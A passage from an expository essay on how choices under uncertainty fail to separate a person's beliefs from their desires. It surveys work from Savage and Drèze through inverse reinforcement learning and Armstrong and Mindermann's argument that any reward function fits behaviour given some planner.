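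Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same criticism in 1990, with an example about currencies. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if an event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she gives the event a probability of 1/2. But suppose a euro will buy one dollar if the event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. She is then indifferent between two euros if it happens and one euro if it doesn't. If a euro is worth the same to her either way, she gives the event a probability of 1/3. Her preferences are the same in both calculations, but the probability depends on which currency the modeller assumes has a constant value.

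In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the economist Edi Karni concludes that it is "untestable" whether Savage's probabilities are a person's real beliefs. A behaviourist can treat these probabilities as the smoker's beliefs by convention, but then has no grounds for saying that her belief changed and not her desire. A mentalist thinks there is a fact about which one changed, but needs evidence beyond her choices to find it.

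### Hypothetical choices, influence and information

One option is to ask the smoker whether she would buy the policy if illness and health were equally likely. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) take this approach in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, combining a person's actual preferences with those she would have under a hypothetical probability. If only the smoker's belief has changed, the policy would again be worth 2 to her, so she should say yes. If her desire has changed, she already thinks illness and health are equally likely, so she should say no.

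Karni and Mongin, in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), point out that this method relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability and doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They favour a method that Karni developed with Schmeidler, in which people also rank lotteries over combinations of states and prizes, such as being ill with 50,000 dollars or healthy with 10,000. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) shows that these rankings, together with a person's preferences over acts, fix unique probabilities for the states she considers possible. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies decisions in which it matters what would have happened otherwise, for instance whether a patient would have recovered untreated. It finds that if people making such decisions compare outcomes only within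 a state, their preferences determine neither their probabilities nor their utilities.

The drawback is that nobody can offer the smoker a real choice between being rich but ill and being poor but healthy. Her answers show what she thinks she would prefer, and she may be wrong.

Real choices could settle the matter if she can influence the event, an idea that the economist Jacques Drèze developed in 1961. Suppose that by being more or less careful, at no cost to herself, she can set the probability of illness anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. She will be careful when she has more to gain from staying healthy and careless when a bet pays her more for falling ill. She therefore evaluates some options with a probability of 0.2 and others with 0.6. A rival explanation of her choices would have to multiply her probabilities of illness by some number A and her probabilities of health by some number B,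 and divide her utilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so

0.2A + 0.8B = 1

0.6A + 0.4B = 1

The only solution is A = B = 1, which changes nothing. If she evaluated every option with the same probability, there would be only one equation, and it would have infinitely many solutions.

Baccelli shows that this reasoning also applies to some people who have no influence over events but don't maximise expected utility. A very cautious person might consider every probability of illness from 0.2 to 0.6 and judge each option by the probability that makes it look worst. She too would use 0.2 for some options and 0.6 for others. Oddly, choices can reveal more about the beliefs of someone who departs from the standard theory than about the beliefs of someone who follows it. Both versions of the argument assume that the person's utilities don't also vary from option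 to option, and her choices can't establish that.

Her reaction to news does not always show whether her beliefs or her desires have changed. Suppose a blood test gives a result that is twice as likely if she is going to fall ill as if she is not. The result doubles the odds of illness whether she started at 0.1 or at 0.5. Under both explanations of this year's choice, the weight of illness relative to health in her decisions rises from 1:9 to 2:9, so both still predict the same choices. A report that the probability is exactly 0.5 would distinguish them if she fully accepted it, because only someone who had thought illness unlikely would then buy the policy. But a researcher who uses this test has to assume that she believes the report.

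*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that how often people choose each option after receiving private information can reveal both their utilities and the range of beliefs they end up with. This proof, too, needs Savage's assumption that a sure outcome is equally good in every state.

Even with that assumption, a realistic amount of data may not separate the two. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents choosing between uncertain options and tried to recover their beliefs, their utilities and how reliably they picked the best option. He estimated reliability well, with the true value falling inside 45 of 50 intervals designed to contain it 90 per cent of the time. His estimates of beliefs and utilities remained imprecise because a more optimistic belief can offset a lower utility. Enough choices between lotteries with known odds would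 isolate the utilities, but in samples of the same size, such choices narrowed the estimates by less than 1 per cent. Helzner also tried the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In two of four tests, the setting that makes their answers more random detectably affected how closely they followed expected utility.

### Inferring preferences from a walk to lunch

A sequence of choices can show something that a single choice can't, such as a plan the agent abandons. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Most of its methods assume that, apart from random mistakes, the agent does what is best for it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that people's mistakes are often systematic. Someone may smoke every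 day while wishing to quit, and a program that treats her smoking as roughly optimal will fail to infer what she values.

Their own program considers many possible agents. Each has its own utilities, beliefs, rate of discounting and tendency to slip, and may be naive or sophisticated about its future choices. If θ stands for one such combination, the program uses Bayes' rule:

P(θ given the actions) ∝ P(the actions given θ) × P(θ)

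It therefore infers beliefs, desires and biases together.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop just before she gets there. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to a nearer branch of the shop. The program infers that she either often makes random mistakes or is naive about temptation.

Her walk limits what her utilities could be. Suppose, for illustration, that she divides any utility that is d steps away by 1 + d. Donuts are worth 10 when she arrives and −10 one step later, while the cafe is worth V one step after she arrives. At the start, the nearest donut shop is 2 steps away and the cafe is 5. Donuts are then worth 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 and the cafe V/7, so she sets out for the cafe only if V is above 5.8. At the door of the second donut shop, with the cafe 2 steps further on, donuts are worth 10 − 10/2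 = 5 and the cafe V/4, so she gives in only if V is below 20. Since she does both, V must be between 5.8 and 20.

Beth reaches the same cafe by a longer route that avoids the second donut shop. She may be a sophisticated agent avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route, believing it was open when it was closed. The program allows for both explanations. Her walk is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the noodle shop was open, but not if she knew it was closed.

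Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. When 120 people knew that the walkers had accurate information and usually liked the cafe, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both walks. Another 71 people, who knew neither of these things, wrote their own explanations. They and the program agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. In a third test, 50 people saw someone go to the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the judges agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split, but they didn't simply assume that people prefer whatever they choose most often. The experiments show that the program reasons somewhat as people do, but not that either is right,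 because the walkers have no real preferences to check.

The program also depends on its assumptions about how people discount the future. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that in a standard model, any present bias and any discount factor can fit the same choices, given suitable utilities. Suppose working today will bring someone 2 units of utility tomorrow, and her choices show that working is worth 1 unit more to her overall than resting. Then the immediate utility of working, relative to resting, must be 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 if she multiplies tomorrow's utility by 0.9, but 1 − 1 = 0 if she multiplies it by 0.5.

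Finding something that affects only future utility helps. Even then, Abbring and colleagues find that one can estimate the product of β and δ precisely, but not each separately. They suggest looking instead at whether people pay to restrict their later choices, though this works only for people who expect to be tempted.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about agents with any non-exponential discounting. Even a complete record of how such an agent behaves in its environment generally doesn't provide enough information about its rewards to determine what would be best for it. "Best" is also ambiguous. In the paper's example, someone buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising, and her earlier and later selves would disagree about whether she should have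 stayed.

### Any goal fits some pattern of mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much an observer could infer without assuming anything about the agent's mistakes. They describe the agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. The observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, which is p(R), and has to work out p and R.

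The table shows three pairs that would fit the smoker's behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Always takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |

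Every reward function fits an agent's behaviour when combined with some planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into choices. A machine trying to serve the agent could therefore never rule out, from her behaviour alone, that its mistake was at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help.

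1. Any pair that fits the smoker also produces her behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Each pair in the table adds only a few lines to a program for her behaviour, so all three are close to the simplest possible.
3. A sensible account of her goals and biases would have to be very detailed. For instance, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
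4. So the sensible account is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

The first two steps are convincing if the programming language is reasonable, but the argument for the last is weaker. A sensible account is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If people do have goals and pursue them with certain biases, the shortest program that produces their behaviour may calculate it from those goals and biases. The pairs in the table would then be slightly longer than that program, since each adds something to it. A sensible account does contain information that the behaviour doesn't, such as which acts are mistakes. But the laws of physics also contain information that a list of all past events doesn't, and they may still be much shorter than the list.

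Favoring the simplest explanation still can't reliably distinguish a pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. Suppose the smoker wants to be healthy and pursues health imperfectly. We can reverse the sign of all her rewards and give her a planner that treats every reward function as the old planner treated its negative. In this second model she wants to be ill, but plans so badly that she makes the same choices as before. Written as programs, the two models differ by a couple of minus signs, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language. Or the shortest program may contain nothing that resembles goals and biases, in which case someone would have to decide which of its parts count as what she wants.

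Looking at how an agent reaches its decisions may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches the bet of a very confident opponent. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two explanations give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs, but her reasoning would show whether she was relying on the cards or on his confidence. To examine that reasoning, an observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards.

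Changes in behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who starts buying a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may be rational and now want the product, or she may want what she always wanted but be worse at getting it because of the advertisement. Everything she does before and after seeing it fits both explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are plausible and which behaviour counts as a mistake. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Evans and colleagues build such assumptions into their program, whose agents can be tempted, misinformed or careless but can't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want.

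### Which assumptions are enough?

Recent researchers have mostly studied what an observer can infer under particular assumptions or from particular kinds of data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that one can always fit a noisy agent's behaviour by setting the reward for each act equal to the logarithm of its observed probability. A reward fitted this way is close to the second pair in the table, and its predictions may fail when circumstances change. But if researchers know the reward, they can infer beliefs. For example, professional tennis players serve to win, so the direction of their serves shows how likely they think each serve is to succeed. If researchers know how the agent plans, they can recover its rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that respond differently enough to its acts. If they don't know how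 it plans, even many environments may not be enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out.

An agent's choices reveal less about its preferences while it is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the agent's average performance approaches the best possible. An observer can then infer which act the agent prefers in each situation, but not how it ranks the others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour also only partly determines an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which limits what we can predict about its actions in new conditions.

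Experiments can reveal more than observation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that if a user of an AI system has a constant bias, her actions alone may never distinguish her from an unbiased user in a different environment. But a series of trials in which no act earns a reward can reveal confirmation bias, which depends on her current beliefs. These results matter because developers train language models on people's choices between answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the rewards learned from these choices can't be treated as measures of people's welfare without further assumptions.

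### Asking the agent

The obvious way to find out whether the smoker's belief or her desire has changed is to ask her. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers a system that has recorded everything a person has done. If two preferences would have produced the same record, any method that relies on the record alone will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however long the record is. A reliable statement of the person's preference could settle the question.

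But her statement may not be reliable. Suppose her choices give illness a ninth of the weight of health, and she says her probability of illness is 0.1. A researcher who trusts her will conclude that she cares equally about both states. But if a deep belief of 0.5 drives her choices, she cares a ninth as much about how well off she is when she is ill as when she is healthy. Any error in her report of her belief produces a matching error in the estimate of her desires.

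Paying a smoker to report her risk of illness accurately doesn't settle whether her beliefs or her desires have changed. Under a common scheme, someone who reports a probability r loses an amount proportional to (1 − r)² if the event happens and to r² if it doesn't. A smoker who thinks illness has a probability of 0.5, but for whom money matters only a ninth as much when she is ill, does best to report 0.1. She therefore gives the same answer as a smoker who values money equally in sickness and in health but underrates the risk, believing it to be 0.1.

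A researcher could instead pay her to predict whether another smoker with the same medical history will fall ill. Her own health then has little to do with whether she wins, so her answer should show what she believes about people like her, though perhaps not what she believes about herself. A smoker might know the risks of smoking but think herself an exception, like the participants in Fedyk's experiment, who overlooked only their own present bias.
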